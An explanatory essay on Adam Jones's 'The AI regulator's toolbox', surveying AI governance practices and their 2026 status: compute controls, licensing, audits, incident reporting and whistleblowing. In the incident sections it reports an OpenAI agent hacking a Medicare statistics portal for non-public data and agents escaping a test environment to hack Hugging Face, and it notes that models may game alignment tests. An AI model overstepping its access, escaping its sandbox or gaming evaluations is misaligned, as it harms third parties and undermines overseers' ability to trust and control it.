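# Adam Jones's "The AI regulator's toolbox" as an introduction to AI governance

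## What is the article, and where is it taught?

"The AI regulator's toolbox" is Adam Jones's annotated list of concrete measures for governing advanced AI. Jones posted it on 10 August 2024 to LessWrong, an online forum where many people who work on AI safety publish, and keeps a copy on his own website. He wrote it mainly for people who want to work in AI governance and don't yet know what work there is to do.

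AI governance means the rules, institutions and company procedures that shape how people build and use AI. It includes statutes on AI as well as a company's internal rules about who may approve the release of a new model. Much of the field concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Training such a system takes a great deal of compute, meaning the computing power used to train or run AI. Jones's basic unit is the "practice", one concrete measure that a government, regulator or company could adopt. One example is licensing, which requires an organisation to get official permission before it trains or deploys certain systems. Another is audit logging, in which a company records key events so that investigators can review them later.

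### BlueDot Impact and Adam Jones

The article came out of BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that trains people to work on the risks of advanced AI. Co-founder Jamie Bernardi started running courses under the name AI Safety Fundamentals in 2021, after taking four years to reach the front of the field and concluding that others needed a quicker way in. Demand grew sharply, and Bernardi and colleagues founded BlueDot in August 2022 with a seed grant from a foundation. BlueDot is now based in London and has an office in San Francisco. By its own figures, it has trained over 5,000 people and raised $35 million. The courses are free and online. In the weekly format, participants read for two or three hours, then discuss the material for two hours in groups of about eight.

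Jones led BlueDot's AI safety training programmes, including AI Safety Fundamentals, and has also advised the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology on AI safety policy. He has since moved to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to work on infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding some of its outputs over others) and on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. The protocol's blog, Model Context Protocol (2025), listed him that September as a maintainer of its public registry and an Anthropic employee. Jones wrote the list while he was still at BlueDot, but he now works for one of the companies that many of these practices would bind.

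### How the article arose

Jones took BlueDot's governance course as a member of staff, partly to check its quality and partly to get a more international picture of the subject. The article, an overview for beginners, was his course project. Recktenwald (2024) also wrote a beginners' overview, *A short introduction to AI Governance*, for the same course in July 2024.

Jones had already written a shorter list of approaches for the exercises in session 7 of BlueDot's alignment course, which deals mostly with the technical problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* (2024), a guide for discussion leaders in the March 2024 round, describes an exercise for which such a list would be useful. Before the session on technical governance approaches, each participant investigated one intervention. In the session, they paired up with someone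 who had picked a different one, taught their partner about the one they had investigated for six minutes without looking at their notes, and then swapped roles. Some participants then had to explain to the whole group, from memory, what their partner's intervention was, how it reduces AI risks and what work had been done on it. That session was the sixth in the March round, but BlueDot Impact's *Unit 7* has the same title in another version of the course, so Jones probably wrote the shorter list for this exercise.

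Several governance professionals told Jones that the short list might be the best list of governance approaches they had seen. Its definitions were extremely brief and it was behind a sign-up wall, so their praise suggests there was little else available. Jones also expanded it because contacts in the field had complained to him about the lack of research on available practices, and because he had watched newcomers start down unproductive paths. His model was the introductory articles that had got people up to speed quickly in technical alignment.

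In an early draft, Jones named the organisations and people working on each practice. He cut the names because he struggled to find anyone for some areas, many people objected to appearing, and the information would soon go out of date. He still names a few organisations in the entry on evaluations (standardised tests of what an AI system can do), including the testing group METR and the UK's AI Safety Institute.

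The text describes practices "as of August 2024", and a note from the same month acknowledges a related paper that came out after Jones had written most of his own. His suggested citation gives only the year and points to the copy on his website. He released the text under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse it with credit.

### What it is for, and what existed before

The article's primary aim is to help newcomers contribute. Jones expected it to make them more likely to start and more productive once they had. Its secondary aim is to align the field's vocabulary, so that even experienced researchers understand each other. Jones found, for example, that organisations defined "evaluations" differently. The UK's AI Safety Institute included both red-teaming (open-ended attempts to find a system's weaknesses) and experiments that measure how much an AI system helps a person with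 a task. Apollo Research, another testing group, included red-teaming but not those experiments, while the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, seemed to treat red-teaming as separate from evaluation. Two people could therefore agree that "evaluations" should be mandatory and have quite different duties in mind. Jones settled on the narrow meaning, standardised tests, and gave red-teaming its own entry.

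Jones argued that a new overview was needed because earlier ones had mapped the field by kinds of work. Readers could learn that some people develop policy, others advocate for it and others implement it, but not which practices those policies would put in place. BlueDot Impact's own teaching material supports his point. In *Unit 7*, the introduction to the governance week of the 2023 alignment course, BlueDot warned participants that most of the readings covered strategy research and field-building rather than specific policies.

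Jones put the UK government's "Emerging processes for frontier AI safety" among the closest existing works to his article. It is also a list of practices, and he recommends part of it as the introductory reading on filtering training data. But he objected that it mostly summarises what companies were already doing, and so leaves out measures such as compute governance, where a state regulates the supply or use of AI chips. A list of current company practice is sensible for a government to publish, but less useful to someone looking for work that nobody has done yet.

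A paper that appeared while Jones was finishing his article is written for a different reader. Bucknall (2024) previewed it in a talk, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, on 20 July, a week before its expected release. Bucknall and his co-authors define technical AI governance as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI." They sort the work by whether it identifies where intervention may be necessary, informs decisions, or enhances the means of carrying policies out. Their paper is the better choice for an engineer who wants a research question, and Jones's article is better for someone who has just heard the phrase "on-chip mechanisms" and wants to know what it means.

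Jones's claim to fill a gap is fair if he means a gap in plain explanation, but slightly overstated if he means one in coverage. The Institute for Law & AI's literature review, *Advanced AI Governance*, listed concrete proposals in November 2023, before Jones's article of August 2024. They include licensing regimes, safety practices inside laboratories, controls on the inputs to AI, pauses in development and new international institutions, and several of them also appear in Jones's article. The review maps lines of research and advocacy for people who want to find their way around the literature, while Jones explains each measure to someone who has read none of it.

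### How it is built

The article has 25 main entries, grouped into four stages of an AI system's life. Jones put each practice at the stage where he thought it fitted best, but noted that many matter at several stages.

| Group | Main entries |
|---|---|
| Pre-training (5) | Compute governance; data input controls; licensing; on-chip governance mechanisms; safety cases |
| Post-training (3) | Evaluations; red-teaming; third-party auditing |
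| Post-deployment (10) | Abuse monitoring; agent identification; customer due diligence; human in the loop; identifiers of AI or non-AI content; input/output filtration; progressive delivery; responsible disclosure programmes; right to object; transparency requirements |
| Cross-cutting (7) | Analysis functions; audit logging; cyber and information security; policy implementation; societal adaptation; taxes; whistleblowing |

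Seven of the main entries contain 26 smaller ones between them, which brings the number of separately explained items to 44. Some well-known practices are among these smaller entries. For instance, incident monitoring, which means tracking and investigating AI systems' failures and near-misses to learn from them, comes under "analysis functions" and is easy to miss when skimming the headings.

The main entries within each group are in alphabetical order. Jones also wanted each explanation to make sense by itself, so that a reader could jump straight to it from a link. This makes the article easy to consult, like a glossary, but the order doesn't indicate importance. For example, robot taxes, which Jones doubts would do much about the most serious risks, get the same kind of heading as the security of a frontier model's parameters.

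A typical entry has four parts. The one on agent identification, for example, starts with a one-line summary of the proposal, which is to develop ways to identify and authenticate AI agents (systems that act on somebody's behalf). The second part explains that when many agents deal with each other and with people, it may become hard to see what is going on or to hold anyone accountable. Jones gives the example of the search company Perplexity, whose software fetched web pages while posing as an ordinary Chrome browser and ignored publishers' requests to stay away. The third part lists work to be done, such as designing identification protocols, building a database of agents, and finding a balance between accountability and privacy. The last part is an introductory reading, here a paper called "IDs for AI Systems".

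The third part distinguishes the article from an encyclopedia by turning a description into a list of possible projects. The entries on licensing and the right to object to an automated decision have explanations but no list of tasks, and for a number of entries Jones found no introductory reading he could recommend.

### Who assigns it

The one course confirmed to assign the article is a fellowship run by MIT AI Alignment, a group at the university. The fellowship devotes a week to governance and liability, and MIT's *Week 7* lists the article last among five core readings. The other four cover a proposal for regulating AI, legal liability for harm, compute governance and US export controls on chips. The organisers use the article to close the session with a broad survey of regulatory tools across the AI lifecycle, and they include "the Regulator's Toolbox" in the session's subtitle. But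 their three learning objectives concern liability, compute governance and export controls, so a fellow could meet all three without reading the article. MIT dates every core reading to 2023 or 2024, though the recommended and further readings include work from 2025.

BlueDot is the more surprising case, because the article would fit naturally in the governance unit "The AI Policy Toolkit" but is not among its five core or two optional readings (BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4*). It is also not among the three readings in the unit of the same title in a shortened version of the course (BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2*). The governance units "How AI is Governed Today" (BlueDot Impact's *Unit 5*) and "Proposals to Govern AI" (BlueDot Impact's *Unit 7*) omit it too, as do the alignment course's public readings on technical governance, the topic for which Jones seems to have written the short list.

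Timing does not explain this. According to BlueDot Impact's *Governance Course* (2025), BlueDot last updated the course in April 2025, eight months after Jones published. The unit on how AI is governed today includes a piece on the California governor's veto of an AI safety bill in September 2024, so somebody revised the unit after the article came out.

A more likely explanation is that BlueDot already had readings that served much of the same purpose. One core reading in the toolkit unit is "Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk", a guide for UK policymakers from two British research centres. According to the summary in BlueDot Impact's audio feed, *AI Safety Fundamentals*, the guide also sets out policy measures, arranging them by stage of the AI lifecycle and ranking approaches from most to least preferable. Jones's list is alphabetical and has no such ranking. BlueDot also assigns some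 of the papers that Jones recommends. "Computing Power and the Governance of AI", his introductory reading on compute governance, is core reading in both the alignment unit and the unit on proposals.

Reading lists are only part of a BlueDot course, however. The short list that led to the article was exercise material behind a sign-up wall. The article's entries are self-contained, which suits an exercise in which each participant picks one intervention and teaches it to someone else. If BlueDot's learners use the article that way, its public reading lists would not show it.

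## What does it propose before an AI system is released?

Eight of Jones's entries cover the period before release. Compute governance, on-chip mechanisms and data input controls apply to what goes into a system. Licensing limits who may build or deploy one. Safety cases, evaluations, red-teaming and third-party auditing produce the evidence that a licensing authority or a cautious company would need. Because Jones lists the entries alphabetically, a beginner could easily miss how much a licence depends on a good audit.

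### Compute governance and on-chip mechanisms

Training a frontier system takes algorithms, data and compute, and Jones argues that compute is the easiest to control. The algorithms are generally known, and most of the data is on the public internet. But a frontier developer needs thousands of AI chips, which cost $30,000 to $40,000 each in 2024, and very few companies can make them.

The Dutch company ASML builds the machines that etch the finest patterns into silicon, using extreme ultraviolet light. TSMC, in Taiwan, buys those machines and runs the factories. Nvidia designs the chips and pays TSMC to make them. Jones compares this to building a house, with ASML supplying the cranes and diggers, TSMC as the builder and Nvidia as the architect. In 2024 he put ASML's share of the etching machines at 100%, TSMC's share of the best chips at 90% and Nvidia's share of AI chip design at 80–95%.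 Those figures are more than two years old and may be out of date. Nvidia's share is probably the least secure, since designing a rival chip is easier than building a rival to ASML's machines. The argument depends only on each stage having few enough firms for a government to regulate.

Jones names three uses for this bottleneck, and the simplest is finding out who has the compute. A government could keep a register of the largest chip owners, require Nvidia to declare its buyers, and require cloud companies such as Amazon to declare who rents from them. Regulators would then know whom to supervise first. Jones admits that this relies on the rough approximations that more compute means a more capable model and that a more capable model means more risk. The US now collects some of this information through export controls. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, companies applying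 to export certain advanced chips must list any remote users that are based in China, Russia and six other places, or are owned by companies based there. The buyer must also vet its own customers. This falls well short of a general register, but it shows the government who rents some of the exported chips.

A government can also deny compute to adversaries. The US was already doing this when Jones wrote, and has since spent much of its effort on closing loopholes. A Chinese company that can't import chips might buy them through a foreign subsidiary, and in May 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that such sales need a licence too. The company might also rent chips in a data centre abroad, which a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses. BIS (2026) said the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in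 third countries.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the rule works. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with its numerical precision. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip when Jones wrote, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them. That is small by frontier standards, as Meta was planning to buy hundreds of thousands of chips in 2024. Operators can't avoid the limit by spreading the work over several sites that function as one. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on large Chinese customers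 after a lawful sale. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

Even a rule without loopholes might work only temporarily, because a system of any given ability gets easier to train over time, as Jones points out in his entry on societal adaptation.

The US has tightened its controls on Chinese use while giving up a much broader scheme. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule also repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and restricted exports of some model weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

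The third use is to build safeguards into the hardware, and on-chip mechanisms have an entry of their own. Jones describes several designs that researchers were exploring:

- A usage meter counts the operations that a chip performs. After a set amount the chip stops working until it receives a new cryptographic key, which the issuer could withhold if smugglers had taken the chip to a prohibited buyer.
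- A location check sends the chip timed puzzles from servers in different parts of the world. Signals take time to travel, so the response times show roughly where the chip is.
- A secure log records key events in training, so that inspectors could check compliance with a future treaty.
- Model authentication lets a chip run only those models that have passed some form of vetting.

Jones's main argument for these mechanisms is that they are harder to bypass than software. Many proposals also include privacy technology that would let a regulator verify how somebody used a chip without seeing their code or data. But none of the changes that Morrison Foerster list for November 2026 requires such a feature. The new controls rely on licences and on what exporters know about their customers.

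A location check wouldn't have solved the rental problem, because a chip in a Malaysian data centre would correctly report that it was in Malaysia even while a Chinese lab rented it to train a model. A usage meter would help only if whoever issued the keys also knew who the data centre's customers were, so the regulator would still depend on paperwork. The hardware proposals seem better suited to catching smuggled chips and verifying treaties.

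### Data input controls

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, such as instructions for cyberattacks, information useful for building weapons, and misinformation. What to remove depends on what the model is for. A model that completes people's emails doesn't need material on how to attack a network, but one for security researchers might. Jones doesn't know whether removing misinformation would help. A model trained on it might repeat it or might get better at recognising it, so he suggests training models with and without it and comparing them.

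More practically, he also suggests writing guidelines on what data developers should remove and building tools to remove it at scale, such as an open-source toolkit for classifying and cleaning data. He thinks the filters should probably focus on high-risk material.

Filtering is especially appealing for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Jones notes that users can cheaply remove the safeguards from such models and that nobody can recall them. Adding knowledge that a model never had takes more work than removing safeguards, although someone with the missing material could still train the model on it.

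### Licensing

Jones describes two forms of licensing. A government can license an organisation and then supervise it, as it does with banks, or it can approve individual training runs, as it does with clinical trials. Licensing organisations requires fewer decisions from the regulator, but a well-run company can still start a dangerous project. Approving each run deals with that problem, but officials have to judge a model before it exists.

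Jones expects licensing to apply only to the largest or most capable models, with a threshold that would need continual updating. He mentions a softer version, a US requirement to notify the government of training runs above a certain size. That requirement is no longer in force, because President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025.

Jones's only real argument for licensing is the comparison with other high-risk industries, and he lists several dangers. Licensing could concentrate market power in a few companies and slow the spread of beneficial uses of AI, including some that would reduce the harm from other AI systems. Regulators might become overconfident. Firms might use their licensed status to promote harmful products that the licence doesn't cover, as has happened in financial services.

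The first of these dangers is now the subject of a major public argument in the US. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation on frontier AI: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, so the legislation would bind his own company. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report that Amodei would let the government block training or releases, and would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

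Anthropic is trying a much shorter wait for now. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company will hold back each frontier-advancing model for 14 days before using it in research on future models' capabilities. It also delayed the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve alignment. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable".

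A power to block training is close to Jones's second form of licensing, except that a company could go ahead unless the government said no, rather than having to wait for approval. A regulator that was slow or short of staff would therefore hold companies up under licensing but let them all proceed under a blocking power.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the industry it covers. VandeHei and Allen quote him as arguing that big labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the many small custom models businesses use can't support those costs. Jones described this danger of market concentration in 2024.

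The strength of the objection depends on the threshold. If the law covers only frontier models, a business that adapts a small model for its accounts department is unaffected, so Sacks's example doesn't work. The objection is more convincing for a company about to reach the frontier, because it would face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor to Anthropic. There is also pressure to lower the threshold. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, particularly those people can download and customise. Covering those too would address more of the risk, but it would also impose the costs Sacks describes.

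By early December there was no such law. VandeHei and Allen counted eleven weeks without new legislation since Amodei's first essay, although the main labs had signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. Amodei wants any federal law to serve mainly as a minimum standard that states could exceed in most areas.

### Safety cases, evaluations and red-teaming

Regulators could base their decisions on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or deploy. The nuclear and aviation industries already use them. The developer defines the system, identifies unacceptable outcomes and justifies its assumptions about deployment. It then divides the system into parts and assesses the risks from each part and from their interactions. Jones adds that an auditor or red team could write an opposing "risk case", and a regulator could consider both.

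Something like this exchange took place in 2026. In August Anthropic published a report that included a section on the risks from AI systems doing AI research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. No regulator had to rule on this disagreement, but one reading only Anthropic's report would have missed it.

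Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, doubts that companies are producing anything like proper safety cases. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that they don't make structured, standardised safety claims that an outsider could verify or disprove.

Much of the evidence in a safety case would come from evaluations. Jones divides evaluations for extreme risks into tests of dangerous capabilities, which measure whether a model could cause great harm, and tests of alignment, which measure whether it tends to. His example of the first kind is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber security. Tests like this are easy to run because a computer can mark them. But a model that knows the answers may not be able to carry out an attack, so a high score is best treated as a reason to investigate further.

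Good results on alignment tests are harder to interpret because, as Cotra points out, it is difficult to tell whether training has just taught the models to game the tests. A model that has learned to do well on them may behave differently elsewhere, so a good score alone doesn't show that it is aligned.

Red-teaming is less standardised. Testers, often with expertise in a particular field, look for weaknesses that nobody thought to write a test for. They may examine the whole product as well as the model, since connecting a model to other software can create new vulnerabilities. Developers can turn what they find into automated evaluations for later models. Jones observed that most red-teaming in 2024 assumed human attackers without AI assistance, and expected that to change. By late 2026 the assumption looked dated. VandeHei and Allen report that unreleased Claude models had found a new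 way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, although the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power. A red team without AI tools may now underestimate what an attacker could do.

### Third-party auditing

A third-party audit is an inspection of an AI system or its developer by independent outside experts. It can cover how the company develops and runs its systems, as well as the systems themselves. Jones thinks that audits can identify risks and check whether a company is following the rules, but he lists several reasons why they were difficult in 2024:

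- Giving auditors a copy of the model weights creates a security risk.
- Nobody had worked out how to do a "white-box" audit, in which the auditor can see a model's inner workings, through the remote connections that outsiders normally use.
- There were no well-regarded, comprehensive standards or certifications for AI auditors.
- Companies had no duty to allow audits, and little reason to want one, because problems that an auditor finds are a headache for them.

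The first two obstacles look much less serious when the auditors work inside the company, because they don't need to take a copy of the weights away with them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary of the resulting assessment, METR kept a team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time posts inside the company for more than eleven weeks and interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of the internal data that Anthropic shared, which included training compute, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts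 for a future one.

METR used this access to study how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much AI was contributing. It estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though according to Bot Mutiny it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%. The study shows that a company can give outsiders a great deal of sensitive information when it wants to, but because it was a study of the company's research, it doesn't settle whether an outside auditor could safely do a white-box inspection of a model.

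Publication was more of a problem, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable concern, since a safety audit shouldn't help other developers move faster, but it meant that the company under inspection was also deciding what the public could see.

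METR had negotiated some protection against this. It could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, say whether its findings depended on them, and freely share its main conclusions about risk. Readers can check parts of the argument, such as the analysis of benchmark scores, but must trust METR on much of the rest. For example, Mowshowitz notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. He suggests that Congress subpoena the company to get the full report. Jones's list covers the risks of giving auditors access but not what they may publish afterwards, which now looks like a serious omission.

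AI auditors still lack standards. Cotra worries that people are "putting the cart before the horse" when they talk about auditing, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Financial auditors, by contrast, can check a company's accounts because accountants broadly agree on how to keep them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests starting with specific safety claims from the developer, which evaluators try to verify or disprove and then report on publicly. Apollo also warns that such evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if the developer gives their findings little weight in its decisions. Standards for auditors are still a good choice from Jones's list for someone looking for unsolved problems to work on.

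US developers still had no general duty to admit auditors like METR. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed Anthropic in promising evaluators the same access as employees, and on 16 November 2026 the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the arrangement as meeting the White House accord, under which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. Because both commitments were voluntary, OpenAI could choose which one to measure itself against. Amodei's proposed legislation would make audits and embedded evaluators compulsory.

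## What does it propose once a system is in use, and what does it leave out?

The other 17 of Jones's 25 main entries deal with systems already in use or apply at every stage. Most help companies and governments identify and monitor users, mark AI-generated content, learn of problems, turn ideas into rules or adapt society to AI.

### Knowing and watching users

Banks have to find out who their customers are so that they can spot financial crime. Jones suggests that AI companies copy the process, known as customer due diligence, which has four steps:

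1. Identify the customer by asking for details that pick out one person or company, including who ultimately owns the company.
2. Verify those details, for example with an identity document and a selfie video.
3. Understand who the customer is and what they want the service for, using their own answers, company registers, fraud databases and their online presence.
4. Assess the risk and decide what would count as suspicious for this customer. Banks repeat this step regularly and report anything very suspicious to law enforcement.

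Jones expects the fourth step to change most for AI. A biology professor at a recognised lab should be able to ask a model about making new pathogens, but questions from the same professor about cyberattacks might be suspicious. It would be the other way round for a legitimate security-testing firm, which attacks computer systems to find their weaknesses. A group that claims to be security testers but whose identity looks doubtful should get no access.

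This lets a company help experts without giving everyone the same dangerous abilities. But it works only for models the company hosts, not for open-weight ones. It also means collecting a lot of personal information, a drawback Jones doesn't discuss in the entry.

Some governments now require narrower checks. The vetting in the US chip-export rule of January 2026 covers customers who rent hardware, not people who use a chatbot. Australia wants AI services to verify users' ages. iTnews' *Australia says it may go after app stores, search engines* reported that the country's internet regulator might push search engines and app stores to block services that don't. An age check is part of the second step, but it wouldn't distinguish the professor from the security tester.

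A customer's risk profile would be used in two other practices. Input and output filtration classifies individual prompts and responses, and can block them. Abuse monitoring looks for patterns across many requests that may each seem harmless. Jones suggests that companies share a register of suspicious users and coordinate their monitoring, so that an attacker can't escape notice by spreading an attack over several providers.

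Other entries limit the system rather than the user. With a human in the loop, a person makes the final decision, such as whether to launch an airstrike that an AI system has recommended. In a weaker version, the system goes ahead unless somebody cancels within, say, 60 seconds. Jones points out that human approval could mean studying each strike or skimming a thousand at a time, and he doesn't think people can supervise everything a highly capable system does. Progressive delivery means releasing a system to a few users first, so the company can withdraw it if something goes wrong. The right to object lets people challenge automated decisions that significantly affect them. EU data protection law already includes this right, but Jones says it is often hard to use.

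### Marking AI content

Jones covers several ways to tell AI content from human work. A company can put a visible label on an image, attach a note to the file or hide a signal in the pixels. It can also keep a database of digital fingerprints for everything its models produce. Provenance standards record each step in an image's history, from the model that made it to the program that resized it.

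Jones is fairly pessimistic about most of these ways to tell AI content from human work. People who want to remove a watermark usually can, and short texts are nearly impossible to watermark robustly. Software that tries to detect AI text without a watermark is inaccurate, and people have been harmed when others trusted its results. Marking human work instead is no easier. A camera could certify that it took a photograph, but someone could photograph a fake picture on a screen with it. Jones still sees some value in watermarks for discouraging lazy misuse and for studying how people use AI.

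The EU has made marking a legal requirement through Article 50 of its AI Act, the bloc's main law on AI. The European Commission planned practical guidance on Article 50 for 2026, according to the page *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. Guidance can specify which marks companies should use, but it can't make them harder to remove.

### Hearing about problems

Responsible disclosure programmes let users and researchers report problems to a company. Some also pay for useful reports, or publish them once the problem is fixed so other companies can learn from them. Jones found in 2024 that most AI companies lacked even basic reporting channels, although many had promised them the year before. Several listed no email address or web form, and most didn't appear to review reports. He suggests sending all reports through a central body, which could pass them on and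 record how each company responded.

Incident monitoring also covers problems that nobody outside the company has noticed. Jones describes it as identifying possible incidents, investigating what happened, working out the underlying causes and drawing lessons to prevent a repeat, then sharing the findings, recommending changes and following up on them.

An Australian case shows how slowly this can go. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then hacked a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

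OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of test and training runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for public tip-offs. Staff noticed the email about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute didn't hear about the breach until nine days after the email.

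Identifying the incident took up to 54 days, and OpenAI then waited at least 29 more before telling the agency. The audit logs Jones proposes might have shortened the first delay, because companies would be able to analyse them in real time as well as search them afterwards. A legal deadline could prevent delays like the second.

Checks on customers would not have helped here, because the agent was OpenAI's own and its task was harmless. The most relevant practice is "securing model environments", which Jones lists under cyber security. It means limiting what a system can reach and making sure it can't break out.

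### What companies now have to report

SB 53, California's main law on frontier AI, passed in 2025. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent threat, they must tell law enforcement within 24 hours, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. The law focuses mainly on catastrophic risks, which an analysis for the California State Assembly describes as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

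Such a high threshold excludes many incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack didn't meet the threshold, probably because SB 53 counts losing control of a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. The Medicare breach hurt nobody either, and any report would have gone to California rather than to the Australian government.

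Jones also wanted investigators to learn from near-misses and unexpected behaviour, and both hacks were useful warnings of that kind. Even OpenAI has asked California to strengthen the law since the Hugging Face attack, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. But with a lower reporting threshold, officials may receive more reports than they can read. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing SB 53, Ziosi and twelve co-authors (2026) say California needs to work out both how to get enough information on serious incidents and how to sort what it receives.

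These choices matter beyond California because New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws with incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). From 1 January 2027, California's emergency office must also report to the legislature every year on the incidents it has reviewed (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). Under the present threshold, the first report may contain little.

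The EU's duties depend on the kind of system. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what people use it for, such as hiring. 2B Advice's *Serious AI incidents* (2025) lists death, serious harm to health and significant disruption of critical infrastructure among the incidents that providers must report. One aim of reporting, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), is to warn authorities early of harmful patterns.

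But this duty, planned for August 2026, doesn't apply yet because the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. AI CERTs notes that general-purpose models have a separate reporting channel under Article 55. Developers of the most powerful models have had to report through it since August 2025, so it is the relevant duty for a company like OpenAI.

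Australia may go further than either. A government review of the Medicare breach recommended that ministers "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). This proposal is closer to Jones's idea, since an AI system can misbehave without hurting anyone. The government accepted the recommendation in November. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review created no duty and set no start date, and the government doesn't plan to legislate until 2027.

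### Whistleblowing

Company reports depend on the company admitting to a problem, so Jones also wants employees, contractors and auditors to be able to speak up. His main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI. As Jones tells it, Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement that would have permanently barred him from taking concerns to a regulator, and expected to lose $1.7 million, or 85% of his family's net worth, as a result. Sam Altman said he hadn't known about this, but leaks later showed that he had approved the provisions the year before. OpenAI changed its exit contracts, but Jones notes that nothing stopped it from using similar terms again.

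Jones suggests protecting whistleblowers from dismissal, cancelling secrecy agreements that would silence them, letting them report anonymously and supporting them financially. He also wants an organisation to receive their reports, but in 2024 he could not find a suitable one in the UK.

SB 53 does some of this. It forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting catastrophic dangers, and names the state attorney general as someone they can report to. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics had wanted. The final text protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who comes across a danger outside their own job might not qualify, and most contractors would not.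 Jones had criticised older whistleblower laws for leaving out contractors.

### Turning ideas into rules

A practice has to become a precise rule before anyone can enforce it. Jones divides this work into writing technical standards, drafting legislation and designing regulators. He thought most AI standards in 2024 were poor, with little technical detail and almost nothing on catastrophic harm, even though regulations often rely on standards to define what companies must do. Legislators have to define terms, offences and penalties, and, as in SB 53, a lot can depend on one definition. UNESCO's *Governing AI* (2026) sets out nine regulatory approaches they can choose from, ranging from light-touch to strict.

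Regulator design covers how an authority organises itself and which cases it pursues. Jones's example is the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, which can fine companies for breaking the law. Companies had reported 50,000 data breaches to it that they thought were likely to put people at risk, but it had issued 43 penalties since 2018, fewer than one per thousand reports.

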